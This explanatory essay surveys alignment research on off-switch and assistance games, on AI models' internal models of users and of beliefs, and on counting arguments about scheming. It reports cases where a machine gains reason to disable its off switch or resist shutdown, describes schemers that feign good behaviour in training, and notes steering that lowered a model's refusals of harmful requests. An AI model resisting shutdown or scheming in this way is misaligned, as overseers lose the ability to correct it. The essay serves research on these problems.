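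This works only because the machine expects the person's decision to depend on whether the action is good. If lightning hit the switch 40% of the time instead, waiting would give the machine a 60% chance of taking an action worth −2 on average, for an expected value of −1.2, so it would do better to switch itself off. A machine that thought the person's decision was unrelated to whether the action was good would also see no benefit in waiting for her. So in this game, the machine's model of the person gives it a reason to accept human control, and a system that knew nothing about people would need some other reason.

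It is hard to find another reason for a machine to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount that Nate Soares and others tried in 2015 to add an off switch to a machine with fixed goals, and could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. In a good solution, as the paper describes it, the machine would neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and would do its job well for as long as people leave it on.

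### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes allow a bad action or block a good one. If the judge in the example is wrong a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. That is still better than the alternatives. But suppose the machine is 95% sure that the action is good:

| Option | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
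| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The confident machine now does better by acting without asking. With these stakes, it stops deferring to the fallible judge once it is more than about 89% sure. If it were 95% sure, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than about one time in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this and thought it was sometimes right. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a machine whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve, they proved that

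incentive to defer = variance of U × how closely approval tracks U − size of the average U × chance that the person overrules the machine.

The machine is therefore more willing to defer when it is less sure and when the person's judgement is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

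Developers cannot simply make a machine extremely unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. They wanted machines to be as uncertain as the evidence justifies, which is hard to achieve and check.

If a machine's confidence is justified, acting without asking does no harm on average. In the example, the person gets 8.5 on average, compared with 7.4 if the machine defers. But suppose a design mistake has made the machine 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%. People would want a working off switch in this kind of case, but the machine will act without giving them the chance to use it. It will estimate an average payoff of 8.5 when the actual average is −2. Deferring to the same fallible judge would have yielded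 3.2.

### When the machine's model of people is wrong

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) showed that even a small chance of a misleading answer can give a machine reason to act without asking. In his example, a machine called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. The gain is only half a point because her answer is seldom a useful "no". If the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

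Alice's answer could mislead Rob because Rob mishears her, she is lying, or she doesn't know what she wants. Developers could tell Rob to assume that people never mislead, but Neth thinks a machine with such a poor model of people would do badly at many jobs. For instance, it would be hopeless at Diplomacy, a board game in which players often deceive each other. A good model of people includes the fact that they are unreliable, which weakens the machine's reason to defer to them.

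Rob might also listen to Alice and then ignore her. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, it would still expect the booking to be slightly worthwhile after hearing her say no. Neth distinguishes valuing information from obeying the person who provides it. He also doubts that every machine would value information. The proof assumes that the machine maximises average reward and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, but no real computer can always revise them correctly. Asking people must also carry no penalty. If the machine that was 95% sure lost more than one point by asking, it would not consult even a perfect judge.

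Neth's most damaging point is that once people can make mistakes, whether a machine defers to them depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and these may be as hard to get right as human values. This weakens the case for assistance games, which appeal to people partly because nobody knows how to write those values down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already given examples in which errors in the machine's model of possible rewards remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He recommended looking for designs that would obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small part of the program has been checked and works correctly.

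Even a perfectly rational person with the same goals as the machine may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, considered cases in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of them, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two a piece of code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

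| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes only when she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant doesn't ask about old code because it knows that old code can't do much damage and the user doesn't know which code it has.

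An assistant that knows nothing relevant beyond what the user knows can always defer without loss. But AI systems will often know a great deal that their users don't, and Garber and colleagues found that partly closing this gap can make the assistant defer less, whether by giving the user more information or by letting the two exchange a limited amount. The user in their example benefits when the assistant bypasses her, so deferring less is not a disaster in itself, but it means that people could not take every bypassed off switch as a sign that something had gone wrong.

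### A machine that has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a serious limitation of their model, in which the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. If the machine could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, investigate U, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, part of MIRI's case against relying on assistance games, develops this into a general objection. A machine might think people have one of three very different goals but not know which. To use invented numbers, acting on its best compromise might be worth 40, and letting people switch it off and pursue their own goal might be worth 60. If these were its only options, it would have good reason to accept being switched off. But resisting, watching people until it knew their goal, and then pursuing that goal with its superior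 abilities might be worth 90, so a machine that expects to learn the goal later has a reason to resist being switched off.

Developers cannot easily prevent this by making the machine assume it has nothing to learn from watching people. The machine accepts shutdown only because it models people's actions as depending on their real goal, and that same model lets it learn from watching them.

Supporters of assistance games have a good reply. If one of the three goals is the real one and the machine finds out which, then what it does with its extra freedom is worth 90 to people, and its resistance was in their interest. The danger comes from a prior that leaves out what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI built to satisfy human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.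 It is uncertain only about the colour, and learning more about colours will never make it reconsider the paperclips.

This reply identifies the problem but doesn't solve it. People want an off switch in case they have made a mistake, and a mistake in the prior is one of the most likely. Anyone who knew how to write a prior that was sure to lead to the right values would hardly need the switch. Uncertainty about goals can still be useful while a machine has much to learn, and researchers might improve their models of human error quickly enough to keep up with the machine. Shah did not like the idea of a machine that works out all human values and then optimises the universe, and believed that Russell didn't either. He was more comfortable with assistance games for limited tasks, where a machine that became certain too soon would have less scope to act on its mistake.

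Other researchers have tried to make machines obedient without relying on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that a small set of explicit safety values is enough to make a machine accept correction in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that these values are strictly ranked and that the machine need not be uncertain about what people prefer. For example, a machine that ranked keeping its off switch working above its task would not disable the switch, however much that helped with the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's less formal idea that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training may produce a lasting willingness to defer.

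If such methods work, a machine could let people switch it off without modeling them in much detail, which weakens the claim that safety requires a model of people. The machine would still need some way to find out what people wanted it to do. Developers would also still have to get the safety values into a trained network, as they would with the wish to serve a person's goals.

### Assistance games with larger systems

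For years researchers studied assistance games mainly in tiny artificial worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-like assistance game in which an assistant helps someone build a house without having seen the plan, which is one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. Their assistant predicts what the person will do next and which blocks belong in the house, then searches ahead for useful actions.

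A simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of a house in 200 actions. With the assistant's help it completed about 80% in 158, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method hardly helped the builder. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

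Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games can replace training on human ratings for language models. Training on ratings rewards answers that fool the raters, and it gives a system little reason to ask what the user meant, because the system is scored on a single answer. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so fooling her brings no reward. The training program in the Minecraft game could calculate that reward because it had the house plan and could count the correct blocks. A set of tests might serve the same purpose for a coding task. But nobody has such a plan for what a user wants from a difficult conversation, and a system might be able to exploit a substitute too.

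Language also makes the list of possible goals endless. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having a language model suggest goals that would fit the conversation so far, drop those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. The assistant then acts on the most likely ones. The language model's knowledge of people thus supplies the possibilities that earlier researchers had to list by hand.

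*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added a way to decide when to ask the user a question. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list things the user might mean and judge how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR simulates how the user would answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook while respecting preferences it had not been told, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

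REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, which is sensible for factual questions. When an action can't be undone, the same reasoning works only if the system recognises this and gives it enough weight. As in the off-switch game, the system consults people when it calculates that asking is worthwhile, so an error in its estimates can lead it to act when it should have asked.

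When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models reason for longer, the models generally asked for less clarification, and their answers did not consistently improve. The extra effort seemed to go into composing an answer rather than considering whether they had understood the question. The users in these experiments were also language models. REVOIR still performed fairly well when its model of these users was inaccurate, but its designers have not yet tested it with real people.

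## Do the systems now being built model people and deal with them?

In 2019, Shah predicted that AI systems would contain models of people. Researchers can now check this by studying the internals of language models whose weights companies have published. He was right about language models, though some early results made their models of people look more accurate than they are. Other kinds of AI systems have become very capable with almost no model of people, so how well future systems model people will depend on how developers train them.

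### Why text prediction rewards a model of the writer

Keeping track of what a writer wants improves prediction, just as keeping track of what a character knows does. Suppose guests' letters to a hotel all begin with the dates of their stay, then half turn into complaints and half into thank-yous. If a network cannot distinguish them, its best forecast is 50% for each, and its average prediction error is one bit. If slight differences in tone let it make forecasts with 90% confidence that are right nine times out of ten, the error falls to about 0.47 bits. Pretraining therefore favours a network that infers writers' aims from such hints.

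A finished model makes similar inferences about its users. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model treats the user as French and quotes the euro. If the same person had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have answered as if to someone in Japan. Choi and colleagues call these inferences the "user model", the part of a human model that concerns the person in the conversation.

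### What a probe can show

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. To build one that distinguishes children from adults, for example, they collect conversations with users whose ages they know, record the activations, and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They then test the probe on conversations they didn't use to train it.

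In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, level of education and social class from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations involving users with specified traits. The best probes identified these traits in new conversations with 94–98% accuracy. They also built a dashboard that displayed the estimates during a chat and let users correct them.

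To correct an estimate of a user's trait, the dashboard shifted the chatbot's activations in the direction that a probe associated with the new value. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. In a test with 30 questions for each trait, GPT-4 correctly matched the altered replies to the traits 93–100% of the time. A second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's message, was slightly less accurate at reading traits than the first but more reliable for changing replies.

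A model's activations can contain information that it never uses. For instance, they carry information about spelling, so a probe could tell British writers from American ones even if the model treated both alike. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a post about experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, reports that the model's activations encoded the user's age, but the model was poor at stating the age or acting on it until the experimenters strengthened the signal.

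A high score may also reveal more about the test conversations than about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score that a simple classifier gets from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

share of the possible improvement = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Earlier researchers trained a probe to separate true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. Word patterns from the first set were useless on the second, scoring 0.49 out of a possible 1, while the probe scored 0.97. The probe achieved 94% of the possible improvement over word patterns, which is good evidence that the model represents truth in a fairly general way.

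Chen and colleagues' probes do much worse on this measure. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words identified the users' traits with 92–98% accuracy, and the accuracy of every probe they used for reading traits was within the classifier's margin of error. Counting words was enough because the invented users' conversations were meant to reveal their traits. Garg concluded that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out a user model. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a similar problem with gender. Its probes recognised wording typical of women or men with 98.8% accuracy, but they recognised the gender suggested by the name at the end of a message with only 71.7% accuracy.

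Garg's criticism applies to reading a trait and leaves the altered replies untouched. Later researchers have relied more on such interventions.

### Changing the user model

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from models' own estimates of their users instead of labelled users. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B about 58,000 prompts and conversations, many of them real chats. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of each user, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user meant harm. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers from which they could recover its answers. They could also change these numbers and write them back into the model.

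In Llama-3.1-8B, changing a trait in this way flipped 78% of the model's answers about it, while a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The targeted changes also flipped 37% of answers about the other 12 traits. Random changes had more effect on Qwen3-8B, flipping 27% of its answers, and targeted changes flipped about twice as many.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether a model's representation of the user affects which requests it complies with. Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When they changed the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign without changing the request, refusals fell to 62%. Changing the user's gender had about as little effect as a random change. The model's estimate of the user's intent therefore affected whether it refused, although the request itself still mattered.

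They also compared their probes with ones that learned from users who announce their traits, following the approach of Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). The scores below run up to 1, and a correct answer is whatever the model itself takes the user to be:

| Probe learned from | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced traits | Announced traits | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
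| Announced traits | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Natural conversations | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The near-perfect scores came from artificial users, and the same probes did badly on natural conversations. A model's estimates can also be wrong about the person. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to read Llama-3.1-8B's user model. On real conversations, the decoder got the user's gender right 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder agreed with the gender the model assumed in its replies 73% of the time, so it predicted the model's assumption more accurately than the model identified the user's gender.

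Artificially adding a signal can make a model act on information it would normally ignore. Removing a signal is a better test of ordinary use, because removal should change little if the model was not using the signal. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote matched conversations that differed only in small hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked five models to recommend films. Hints associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations. Where recommendations shifted, the size of the shift often correlated with the change in activations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

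Yan and colleagues then removed the signal for one group from three of the models while the models were writing their replies. This could suppress the effect on the recommendations, and it often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction occasionally increased the stereotyping.

These are all fairly small open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, studies one of the company's commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions often contain wrong details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

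Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. The model had learned, without anyone intending it, to detect signs of a user's native language because this helped it predict those answers.

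### Keeping track of what other people believe

A user model covers one person, but predicting how several people will act requires tracking what each of them believes. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In the standard test, called a false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to use her outdated belief instead of the marble's real location.

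*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B handle simple stories about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in the cup. The paper proposes that the model labels each person, object and drink by its order of appearance. The model would use the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label "second drink", then use that label to fetch the word "coffee".

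They tested this with a second story in which the right answer was the first drink mentioned, tea. They copied activations from this story into the model as it processed the first one. If the activations contained the answer itself, the model should now answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", it should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying from the middle layers consistently produced "beer". Copying from later layers, after the model had fetched the word, produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Another label records whether one character can see what another is doing, and the model uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

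This is strong evidence that the models follow a procedure and do not just recall familiar stories, but the procedure may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with photographs that no longer match the scene and with Python variables that keep an old value after the original has changed. It measures how much each of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads, the components that move information between words, contributes to the answer.

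Largely the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The pattern for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Sahin and colleagues then adjusted 22 of these heads. An adjustment derived from photographs shifted answers to belief questions slightly more than one derived from beliefs. The same adjustments had almost no effect when shuffled among the heads. Transfer was weaker in other directions. An adjustment derived from beliefs had only 36% as much effect on code questions as one derived from code.

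People may be different in this respect, since brain imaging has found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that language models may also have some mechanisms that handle only beliefs. But if many of the mechanisms are general, a system could develop them without reading any stories, and would then need only some facts about people to start predicting them.

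### Tests with altered questions

Early scores on theory-of-mind tests were hard to interpret because the classic stories appear so often in training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski asked an assistant who did not know the hypothesis to write forty new false-belief tasks, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person expected chocolate.

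Models did even worse on harder tests. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a program searched for stories that are difficult for models. GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right, and Llama-3.1-70B got none right. These scores don't measure normal performance, because the stories were chosen for their difficulty, and adults sometimes fail altered tasks too. But a model that tracks beliefs reliably should not score this low.

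More recent models do much better on simple stories. In a 1,350-trial experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, even when it spent little time reasoning. GPT-4o assigned that container 43–77%, depending on how much the prompt revealed about the object's new location, and GPT-4o-mini assigned it 12–35%.

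De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new tasks based on Ullman's kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, so that models could not rely on having learned the published versions. Models trained to reason before answering coped better with altered tasks and different wordings. De Haan and colleagues thought that these models had become more reliable at finding the right answer, and had probably not acquired a new kind of theory of mind. That reliability may be what matters for predicting people. Developers have since released more capable models than those tested, so failures by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now weak evidence about leading systems.

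Some weaknesses may be more lasting. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models identified people's mental states well but predicted their behaviour much less well. For example, a model may recognise that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and still predict that she will put it back. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers probed two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, irrelevant changes of wording disturbed the representation of a character's belief more than the representation of the actual facts. A system with this fault would model people, but it would make mistakes that a person would not.

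### Systems that know almost nothing about people

None of this means that a capable AI system has to model people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. It has to anticipate good replies, but it does not model opponents as people who get tired or bluff. AlphaFold, the example that Shah conceded, learned from protein sequences and structures, which contain hardly any information about what people think.

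Both programs are specialised, and their designs differ from a language model's. Garg's paper includes two closer comparisons. Othello-GPT is the same general type of network as a language model, but it learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe on its activations was 99% accurate, against a floor of 81%, at classifying each square as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. Another network, scGPT, learned from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and its activations partly captured how much that activity varies for biological reasons.

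Training on prediction led Othello-GPT to represent a game board and scGPT to represent the biology of cells, because their data was about those things. Language models represent people mainly because people wrote the training text and appear in so much of it. Training on different data could produce a system with very little information about people, but Othello-GPT and scGPT cannot follow an instruction in English or work on a problem that a user has just described. Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about whether a much more general system could also do without human text.

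### Agents that do most of their work alone

Developers increasingly train general-purpose models on tasks that a program can score. Large teams of AI agents can now work for days with few messages from people, as in OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. An agent in such a team might read little except mathematics, code and messages from other agents, though it may still have the model of people it acquired in pretraining.

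De Haan and colleagues' results suggest that it does. The reasoning models they tested had a lot of automatically scored training and became more reliable at theory-of-mind tasks. De Haan and colleagues also cite research in which such training mostly helped a model find answers it could already reach after pretraining. If that is right, the training builds on what the model knows rather than replacing it. The comparison was not well controlled, though, because commercial models differ in many other ways and developers also train them on conversations.

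Neural networks can lose skills that later training never uses, so long enough training on mathematics might gradually weaken a system's model of people. Commercial developers have reasons to prevent this, since they want a single system that can both solve problems and behave well with customers. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one version of Beam with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on principles of safe behaviour, then combining the abilities of both in the final model.

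Most AI systems also still deal with people. Chen and colleagues cited a figure of more than 100 million ChatGPT users in 2024, and more than a billion people now use AI. Some talk to a chatbot, while others hand over whole tasks. Delegating a task takes fewer messages, but it can give the system more information about the person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, receives the user's account email address, and an agent that works in somebody's files can find out much more.

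In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information changes what an agent does. They ran Claude in Claude Code with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality.

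Claude's confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. The invented colleagues had a similar but smaller effect, so the employer's name alone does not explain the drop. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. In the main runs, less than 1% of Claude's visible reasoning mentioned a recognisable user.

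The average effects were small, and the researchers supplied the identities. But even in a programming tool, the models connected a name with what they had learned about that person and adjusted their answers. Zhong and colleagues do not yet know whether the effect grows over long tasks, when an agent has more time to adapt to its user.

### Removing people from the training data

If AI systems learn to model people mainly from text, developers might try to filter people out of that text. Researchers have had some success with other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing documents on the subject before pretraining, using a series of filters that included a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is about removing single words or parts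 of words instead of whole documents, calls document filtering highly effective against knowledge of biological and similar weapons.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour. It can also make a model harder to tamper with. But it is expensive, and filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data.

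Knowledge of people is much harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons, even though it is a broad area. Only a tiny share of documents would help somebody make a weapon, but a filter for people would have to discard nearly all fiction, news, history, letters and online discussion. The remaining text would still contain information about people, because people wrote it. Physics textbooks include warnings about common student mistakes, and programmers leave comments explaining to the next programmer why the obvious solution failed. Garg's floor shows how much a classifier can learn about a writer from word patterns alone.

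Some developers already remove information about individuals. Beam's developers filtered sensitive personal details out of its pretraining data. This protects privacy but leaves in almost all general knowledge about people, so a model trained on the filtered data may still have learned how people react to a threat.

Even a very good filter might not be enough. Early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data, and Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that code alone could teach a system part of what it needs to track beliefs. Developers could instead suppress a system's model of the user after training, as Yan and colleagues did for single traits. But whether Yan and colleagues could remove one trait's influence without disturbing another's depended heavily on the system and the trait, and the system kept the rest of its knowledge about people.

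### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether agents keep their models of people by saving copies of an agent throughout a long course of automatically scored training and giving each copy the same tests. They would compare probe results with a baseline, compare the effect of removing signals about people with the effect of removing random signals, and ask each copy to predict what somebody will do in new stories. A steady decline in the results over training would suggest that systems that work mostly alone eventually lose much of what they know about people.

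Testing whether a general system needs to model people at all would cost much more. Researchers would have to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary text and the other on formal proofs, code without comments, scientific measurements and the kind of artificial worlds that Kumar and Garrabrant proposed. They would then give both models the same automatically scored training in mathematics and science.

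The second model would not understand a story in English, so the researchers would have to test it another way, such as with a grid on which one figure moves an object while a second figure's view is blocked. If the model matched the first in science but could not predict what the second figure would do, something like Hubinger's STEM AI would be feasible. If it fell far behind in science, that would support Shah's view that it is much easier to learn reasoning from people than to rediscover it. If it did well at both, keeping people out of the training data would not be enough to stop a capable system from learning to predict them.

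## Does deliberate training give a system the goals its developers meant?

A system with a good model of people can use it to help them, to deceive them or for something unrelated to them, depending on its goals. Goertzel answered the random-mind argument by saying that developers choose what they build. Researchers can now examine trained networks to see how well the networks' goals match what the developers intended.

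### Counting networks

The dispute over counting moved to modern networks with an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in a 2023 report. On this argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high score, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves all of them. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, and, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

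Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody, which argues that training will probably produce a network that overfits, meaning one that memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. According to the parody, there are "more" networks that overfit because they can do anything outside the training set, whereas a network that succeeds on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function.

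Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. It trained on only 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all 992 right. By a rough calculation, only one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> of those gets even half of the remaining problems right. A random draw would never find one, but networks trained this way did generalise to new problems.

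Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who produced networks that overfit by deliberately rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5% on new examples. Training can evidently be vastly more likely to produce one kind of network than another.

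Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. One puzzle they cited against it is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer depends on how the line is drawn. It is one third if you join two random points on the edge, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

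In May 2026 a LessWrong contributor used the same puzzle to argue that a count of possible goals depends on how one describes the possibilities. An opponent replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description not tailored to include them. The contributor answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution routinely produces legs. The contributor still thought that counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train AI.

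### Which versions survive

Carlsmith had already conceded that the version he found most convincing was "not especially principled". In his reply, he imagined a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. If we know only that Bob ate out there on Saturday, we can sensibly guess that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn very little about his taste in food. In the same way, Carlsmith argued, the fact that training avoids overfitting does not show that it avoids schemers. A critic would have to say what training favours and then show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

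Other defenders said they had never meant to count functions. Hubinger, who proposed STEM AI, argued that a proper count favours general rules over memorising, because a short rule leaves more of the network free to vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network can store 1,000 bits, a rule for addition takes 100, and a table of the training examples takes 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free, so 2<sup>900</sup> settings of the network contain it, compared with only 2<sup>400</sup> for the table, which leaves 400 bits free. This count correctly predicts that networks generalise, which answers the parody, but it does not show whether an honest goal or a deceptive one would be more common. A schemer's goal could be very short, but the system would also need room for the pretence.

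Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had proved theorems about power-seeking, accepted in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that counting settings of the weights is more appropriate than counting functions. But he thought nobody understood networks well enough to do it, and until somebody did, he considered the counting argument worth almost nothing. He was writing about models that get pretraining and a little training on human ratings, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. Many leading systems are now trained this way, so his reassurance applies to fewer of them than it did in 2024.

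*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a result about which policies, or rules for choosing actions, reinforcement learning tends to find. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well, and in a small grid-world experiment this happened in sudden jumps. If large systems behave similarly, a simple wrong goal might form early and last as long as it doesn't reduce the reward.

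This exchange refutes counting arguments that treat all minds, goals or functions as equally likely. Weighting each network by how easily training finds it is sound in principle, but nobody can yet do this for goals. The more modest point that many goals can earn the same score still holds. The comparison with overfitting fails here because testing on new examples reveals overfitting, but a competent schemer would pass those tests too.

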